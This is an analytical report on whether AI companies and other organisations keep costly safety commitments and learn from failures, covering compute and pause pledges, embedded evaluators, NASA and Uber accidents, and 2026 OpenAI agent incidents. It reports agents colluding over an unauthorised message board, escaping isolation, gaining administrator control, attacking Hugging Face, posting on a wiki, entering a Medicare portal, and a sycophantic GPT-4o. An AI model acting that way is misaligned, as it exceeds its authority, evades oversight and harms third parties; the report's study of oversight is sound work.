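In the studies where written values seem to have affected people's work, somebody usually had the power to insist on them. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profits. Eight of them described a board that reviewed algorithms. At both financial firms, the board had to approve models by consensus. Three boards could not make decisions, including the only one at a technology company.

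Participants thought a board worked best when senior leaders supported it and when it was part of an existing review process. They saw the conflict with profit as the greatest obstacle. It is less clear whether the boards prevented harm, because half had no stated measure of success. One board counted the problems it caught before a system went into use, which is a sensible measure. Another relied on the absence of public failures, which is weak evidence of success if failures are rare.

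Values also affected work when they became part of someone's job. Deng and colleagues report that some companies made good documentation a measure of staff performance, which motivated staff to keep at a laborious task. But rewarding documents risks symbolic compliance. Some developers made a habit of fairness testing, especially where their organisations helped them learn the tools. Practitioners also asked for tools that fitted their existing routines.

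Outside pressure often persuaded managers to pay for this work. Staff cited European privacy law, and companies sometimes prepared for a new law before it applied to them. Work on explaining a model's decisions gained support when customers asked for it. In these cases the written value may have mattered less than the law or customer demand. But legal pressure was not always enough. Some organisations in finance, recruitment and healthcare formally required fairness testing but assigned nobody with the expertise to do it.

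Staff also needed time and a recognised right to object. The team that rejected photographs had what one member called the "luxury of time", because it worked at a research institute. Another of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's participants refused to share information about trafficking victims with the police. His unit was explicitly responsible for protection, which gave him a justification that colleagues elsewhere might have lacked. A written value may be most useful when someone who already wants to do the right thing can cite it against a more powerful colleague.

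These conditions tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much the written values contribute. A company that enforces its code probably also gives its reviewers more time and has leaders who care about the result. An AI company could separate these influences by randomly assigning testing teams to two equal groups, giving both the same written standard for suspicious passes but only one the authority to delay a launch. After six months, it could compare how many suspicious passes each group had investigated and how many launches had changed as a result. A third group without the written standard would show whether the standard had any effect on its own.

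## Do AI companies keep commitments that become costly?

Companies give up little by professing most of the values in these studies. AI companies have also made promises about computing power, weapons, pauses and inspection that are precise enough for outsiders to notice a breach. Outsiders learn little about a company from such a promise until keeping it means giving up something the company badly wants.

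### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to find ways to steer AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is processing power, which comes from scarce, expensive chips. OpenAI needed the same chips to serve a fast-growing number of ChatGPT users and to train its next models.

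The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Leike as writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports these complaints alongside OpenAI's promise to give the team a fifth of its compute, and counts eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left the company. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to a fifth and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

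According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research groups. Altman conceded that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Leike had fallen out with the leadership, so he was not a neutral witness, but he ran the team and knew how much compute it received. OpenAI could have rebutted him by giving that figure, but neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disclosed it.

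The wording would have made the promise hard to check even with that number. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and another 900 over the next four years. A fifth of the compute "secured to date" would be 20 units, or 2 per cent of the eventual total. Later in 2024, The Decoder reported, Altman reaffirmed a pledge to give at least 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources to "safety measures". He presented this as the same pledge, though it now covered more compute and a broader purpose. On the invented figures, it could mean 200 units, but safety measures might include filtering ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI has to do anyway to sell the product.

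### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

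The pledge may have cost Google money almost at once. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked government certification for some of the work, so it might not have won anyway.

By the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to defence work. On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its whole list of things it would not build. It instead promised human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", a standard that Google applies to itself. A system that picks out enemy soldiers for attack would have broken the old pledge, but could satisfy the new principles if its use was lawful.

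Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. They may well believe this, but power inside the company had also shifted. In 2018 protesting staff had forced Google to give up a contract, but in April 2024 it dismissed dozens of workers who had protested against its cloud contract with Israel.

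### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most demanding promise of the three. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 made the safeguards it required depend on the dangerous abilities its models acquired. Anthropic committed in advance to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception in a footnote to its revised policy, reserving the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made competition a central consideration. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

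The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a pause if a model was dangerous and its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 requires one only if Anthropic also judges that it is well ahead of its competitors. That condition is least likely to hold in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. In return, the company took on new duties to publish Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the safeguards it plans.

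Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. This is the position of the lone careful company in the two-company game. The argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By the time Kaplan spoke, competitors and governments had not adopted the comparable limits Anthropic had hoped for, and a pause had become a more realistic prospect.

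Much now depends on how candid Anthropic is in its Risk Reports. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the February 2026 report's section on the danger that AI will automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how staff used its models, and METR thought the small sample and the framing of the questions made the results weak evidence about overall risk.

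The August report raised a different problem, because its public version left out a doubt that Anthropic had expressed in a private version shown to METR (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it also put its central estimate just below two, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

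The doubt mattered because the policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the review's findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Within nine months of replacing its commitment to pause with reports, Anthropic had published one report that its reviewers found unconvincing and another that sounded more certain than its authors were. The public knows this only because Anthropic let METR read the private version and publish its criticism.

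### Promises of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to accepting embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside an AI company to check its safety claims. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, and promised the assessors "employee-like access".

This would be a large change from earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Giving evaluators real access is risky for a company because they may learn trade secrets or publish something embarrassing. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had become more open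 as talks went on.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's Reuters report, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, adds that the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company is also encouraging staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

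METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report, but its scope is narrow and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic had also given access to an outsider before it made any such promise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research.

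Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also have government authority, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

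A separate METR investigation, which Anthropic began planning before the September promise, provides evidence about what the public will learn from such access. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

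Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that withholding the causes of the acceleration made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing them would show competitors how to speed up too. This reason is serious, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

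### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. Their tasks are much narrower than Altman's phrase suggested.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

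ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes unreleased model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, which is far more than an outside tester would normally see.

The programme departs furthest from employee-like access in its limits on contact with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four organisations really seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging service on which staff discuss their work. If Apollo is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so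 an engineer worried about her manager would have good reason not to approach Apollo.

The rules on publication are more balanced. OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something in conversation with staff, such as that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, it can publish this only once OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from a log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom, because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

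thezvi, which sets out these terms, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, arguably the main reason to have an inspector inside. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour and wanted to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller.

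The strongest criticism came from the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in early October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). The three had warned that the company might use their dismissal to retreat from outside evaluation. OpenAI answered at the time that it remained committed to bringing in evaluators and agreed with the researchers' recommendations, NPR reported. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

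OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally. It also said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which AI companies promised independent assessments. OpenAI seems to be keeping that looser promise.

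OpenAI's pilot has been useful, but it has not yet met Altman's own promise of "employee-like" access. Participants can speak only to approved staff and cannot read internal messages, and few employees would recognise a job with those limits. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but Anthropic also had no standards to follow and went much further a month earlier. If OpenAI widens access in 2027, the programme will look like a slow start.

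### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

These cases became news because something seemed to have gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often companies keep their word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide because it covers all 16 companies that had made a set of eight commitments to the US government since 2023. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

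The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They initially agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the disagreements. That level of agreement is modest, since two people answering at random would agree half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

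The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13. Companies did best where the commitment suited their business or hardly applied to them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, but half the companies made no models of that kind and mostly received the points automatically.

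Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only 17 per cent is compatible with the scores it reports for individual companies. The low scores may partly reflect secrecy, because describing defences in detail helps thieves. Secrecy is a less convincing excuse for the eight companies that scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, since such a scheme works only if people know about it.

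A company can score highly despite breaking a promise. OpenAI received the point for advancing AI safety research in the year it disbanded its superalignment team, because the question was yes-or-no and did not measure how much research a company did. It did fail the question about empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection passed. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues also scored companies on what they disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score zero. They could not tell whether companies had acted because of the commitments or would have done the same anyway.

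### When a company accepted the cost

After Leike's resignation in 2024, Altman and Brockman wrote that they were not yet sure when new models would reach OpenAI's safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company had also paused some training after that summer's incidents.

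Shelving a finished model wastes some of the money spent on training it and gives competitors time to catch up. OpenAI could go on selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra, however, which reduced the loss. A model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, since no business wants an agent that accesses systems without permission. Commercial interest therefore partly favoured shelving the model, as safety did, and so did fear of regulators after the attack on Hugging Face. A model that customers loved and only the safety team distrusted would be a harder test of whether the company keeps its commitments.

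Anthropic accepted a clearer loss in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause. It had refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic held to both limits, and at the end of February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Commercial interest does not easily explain this, although the refusal probably appealed to some customers and recruits. The same leaders kept one costly commitment and abandoned another in the same month, so a general verdict on whether a company keeps its word may be too crude to be useful.

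### Broken promises and honest revisions

The table probably makes the industry look worse than it is, because journalists are much more likely to report a notable failure than a kept promise. For instance, in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had established that its policy required them, and this received much less attention than the later retreat.

| Commitment | What made it costly | What the company did | Its explanation |
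|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of its secured compute for superalignment | Products and new models needed the same chips | Disbanded the team, then restated the pledge more loosely | Research groups would take on the work |
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Defence contracts, which competitors were pursuing | Deleted the pledge in 2025 | Democracies should lead in AI |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Competitors would carry on | Made a pause depend on having a lead, and added public reports | Stopping alone would help nobody |
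| Anthropic, 2026: embedded evaluators | Trade secrets and awkward findings | Gave six METR staff wide access | It wants to be publicly accountable |
| OpenAI, 2026: employee-like access for evaluators | Trade secrets and awkward findings | Began four narrower assessments | No standards exist yet, and access will deepen |
| OpenAI, 2024: delay releases if safety requires it | Lost sales and time | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authorised scope in tests |
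| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Government business | Refused to drop the limits | AI is too unreliable for such weapons, and such surveillance is undemocratic |

A company can revise a commitment honestly and publicly and still break a promise. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely have concluded that pausing alone would do no good, and they published the new policy for anyone to criticise. But an employee who joined in 2023 because of the pledge, or a politician who saw less need for a law because of it, had relied on a promise that Anthropic later broke.

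A company has a stronger reason to revise a commitment if it has learned something it could not have foreseen. Competition was foreseeable, since Google and Anthropic both had strong competitors when they made their pledges. Discovering that a safeguard does not work, or that a test measures the wrong thing, would be a much better reason to revise a policy. Google had at least warned in 2018 that its list might evolve, so its staff had some notice.

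It also matters whether a company changes its commitments openly. Google and Anthropic replaced one text with another, so anyone can compare the two and object. OpenAI has never announced that it was withdrawing its computing pledge or its offer of employee-like access. Altman restated the pledge in different terms, and the company announced its assessors without mentioning the offer of access. Outsiders had to work out for themselves that the terms had changed, and staff had no new policy to argue against.

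A company that wants to be able to revise a commitment could specify in advance what evidence would justify a change, and let an outside party decide whether that evidence exists. It could also give several months' notice before a weaker policy takes effect. Anthropic could have done both with little sacrifice in 2023, when a pause still seemed a long way off.

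## Can organisations admit error and unlearn?

Discovering that a safety policy does not work is a good reason to revise it, but someone in the organisation has to admit the failure first. The changes that follow can be shallow or deep. A company might find, for example, that its coding agent passed a test using a borrowed password. If the company deletes the password, it has fixed the error. If it also requires someone to read the log before accepting a pass, it has changed a routine. It has unlearned something only if its staff stop assuming an agent is safe because it passes its tests.

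Outsiders can usually check whether an organisation has repaired a fault or introduced a routine. It is harder to confirm that it has abandoned an assumption, because people can sincerely renounce a belief and still act on it. The best evidence is what the organisation does about a later problem where the old and new beliefs would lead to different decisions. NASA has faced such problems, and investigators recorded its decisions in unusual detail.

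### O-ring damage before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one.

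Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how the engineers then measured the erosion, tested a ring with considerably more material missing, and found that it still sealed. They concluded that the joint had a margin of safety. Vaughan found that the same sequence kept recurring over the following years: a sign of danger, a formal acknowledgement of it, an analysis, a formal decision to accept the risk, and another launch. Each safe return then became evidence for the next decision. By 1985 engineers could find erosion reassuring if it was no worse than before.

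Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to the schedule. After one ring burned through in April 1985, for example, the manager of the booster project imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it before each one, as the procedure allowed. If she is right, there was little misconduct, so punishing it would not have prevented the accident.

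The forecast for Challenger's launch was far colder than for any earlier flight. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA to wait until the joints reached at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Their worst gas leak had happened at that temperature, but they had also seen a leak at 75 degrees, and they could not calculate how much the cold mattered. The engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, although these reviews normally required them to show that it was safe. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

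### Foam damage before Columbia

NASA stopped shuttle flights for 32 months. It redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and created a new safety office at its headquarters. No booster joint caused another accident.

But on 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, and hit its left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing when Columbia returned on 1 February, and all seven crew members died. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam that could hit the shuttle, yet technicians had to replace more than 300 heat shield tiles after debris damaged them on the first flight in 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found foam loss on over 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Because crews had returned safely despite the damage, managers had come to treat it as a maintenance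 matter. When foam dented a booster in October 2002, they ordered a study but allowed its deadline to move to after Columbia's planned landing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's chapter on history compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents and identifies assumptions that had survived the reforms made after Challenger. Managers still took a safe return as proof that a hazard was tolerable, and people with doubts still had to prove that there was danger. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests because nobody had established a need for the pictures through the proper channels. The engineers therefore had to show that the damage might be serious without the pictures they needed to show it.

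The chapter on organisation explains why the new safety office made so little difference. The commission on the Challenger accident had wanted an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set one up at headquarters, but safety staff elsewhere still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Pressure to launch had also returned, with managers working towards a space station deadline in February 2004. Some had a screen saver that counted down to it.

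Vaughan worked for the board and drafted much of the history chapter, so its agreement with her book does not independently confirm her theory. However, the requests for pictures and the slipped deadline are documented facts that do not depend on her interpretation.

NASA's behaviour after Columbia is more encouraging. The next shuttle flight, in July 2005, also lost a large piece of foam, but it missed the shuttle. NASA then stopped shuttle flights for almost a year. Before Columbia, it would probably have counted the flight as a success. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety formally opposed the next launch because of the remaining foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Their objection was on record and Griffin had to give his reasons in public,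 which is an improvement even if the decision could be seen as a return to old habits.

The shuttles flew 22 missions after the Columbia accident without another loss. This is weaker evidence of unlearning than it seems, because NASA would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing all 22 safely if the risk had stayed at its earlier level of two losses in 113 flights.

### Uber after Tempe

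In March 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel had been watching a video on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not prepared it for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. They had also made it wait a second before responding to an emergency, to prevent needless braking, and had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the car was driving itself.

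In its 2019 report, the NTSB gave the employee's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and supervision of its test drivers, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had no safety division. It had recently reduced the staff in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely looked at the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones. Five days before the crash, an operations manager, Robbie Miller, had warned executives by email that the cars were having too many accidents.

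Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It then put a second person back in each car, monitored drivers live, kept the Volvo's braking system on and removed the one-second delay. It also began building a safety management system, a standard method in aviation for finding and reducing risks. The NTSB said these changes had begun to address the failures and told Uber to finish the work.

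Uber seems to have gone further than NASA did after Challenger, because it stopped assuming that one attentive person would make up for whatever the software missed. It also had strong outside reasons to change, since Arizona had suspended its tests and it could hardly have returned to public roads anywhere unless officials trusted it. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, which fits Susan Silbey's complaint that individuals with little authority carry the blame. Uber sold the unit in December 2020, so nobody can know whether its new habits would have survived uneventful years, which is when NASA lost its own.

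### What the testers of GPT-4o noticed

AI companies have begun to publish accounts of their own failures. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how the update got through review.

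Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the new model. Some of them thought this update "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The model scored well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company launched the update because of the users' reactions, began withdrawing it three days after completing the release, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

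The trial was badly suited to finding this fault. People often like flattery, so asking them whether they like a model will not reveal that it flatters them too much. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it thought had probably weakened a signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users' liking for flattery may therefore have helped both to cause the problem and to hide it. The testers were in a similar position to Thiokol's engineers. Their impressions were the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval, but they were vague, while the figures looked precise.

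OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and began treating problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as safety risks that could stop a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when trials looked good. This comes close to abandoning the assumption that numbers outweigh judgement. The commitment has not had a clear public test, however. It would matter most for a model with excellent results and uneasy testers, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after poor test results.

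### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

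People at OpenAI had seen parts of this earlier. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to the hacking test and saw agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop.

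On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and blocked the flaws they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July.

The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and others had identified it eight days earlier. Vaughan called a similar pattern at NASA structural secrecy. Information gets lost in the way an organisation divides its work and passes reports upwards, even when nobody hides anything. OpenAI's leaders saw a security fault in a piece of software and fixed it competently, but they missed the more important fact that agents had begun to cooperate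 without permission.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, after another alert. It told the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first observation in May.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs had contributed to the attack, and that some of those signs should have led it to act sooner. The wording is slightly softer in the technical report, where early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The report also explains much more about software and training than about why information failed to reach the people who needed it. OpenAI said it was still reviewing its escalation process.

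OpenAI's account of what its staff knew has no independent check, because the outside investigation was too narrow to provide one. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' actions and reasoning, though most had small gaps. But OpenAI set the dates they could consider and agreed to seven questions, all about the agents and the test. The company's own investigation, its safeguards and its planned remedies were outside the scope. According to The Decoder, METR's idea of a full investigation also includes looking for root causes and assessing whether the planned remedies would address them.

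### The pauses of August and September

Besides making repairs after the attack, OpenAI wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests, which it had not done during the test that led to the attack. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

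The 30-minute rule is probably the most significant change, because somebody would have to show that it was safe to continue a test. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. NASA failed to reverse the burden of proof in this way after Challenger.

In August, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI described the resulting engineering work and research delays as significant but gave no figure.

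The new routines were tested on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In June and July, OpenAI had first let a test continue and then restarted it two days after finding a serious breach. This time it paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), resumed training on 1 October.

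On this later problem, an old belief and a new one would have led to different decisions, and this time OpenAI decided differently. It also attacked its own defences before the restart, which was a way to learn without another accident. The response still had a flaw, because the automatic switch-off did not work. The pause lasted at most 11 days and followed two months of public criticism, so it does not show what OpenAI would do under less public pressure. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses from a review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

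### Telling the people affected

An organisation can admit an error privately long before disclosing it. On 4 September 2026 Sydney Von Arx's group, the Nightingale Collective, reported that OpenAI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the activity, and promised rules on reporting such behaviour.

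According to Fortune (2026), the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI corrected the error without telling the public. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is a real change in routine, but OpenAI announced it only after outsiders had discovered the wiki episode.

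The delay was more serious in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack led it to review old training and test runs. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days later, by emailing a public address for reporting security problems.

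The government was also slow. Its security staff first saw OpenAI's email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only nine days after OpenAI sent it. But OpenAI could have prevented much of that delay by phoning a senior official.

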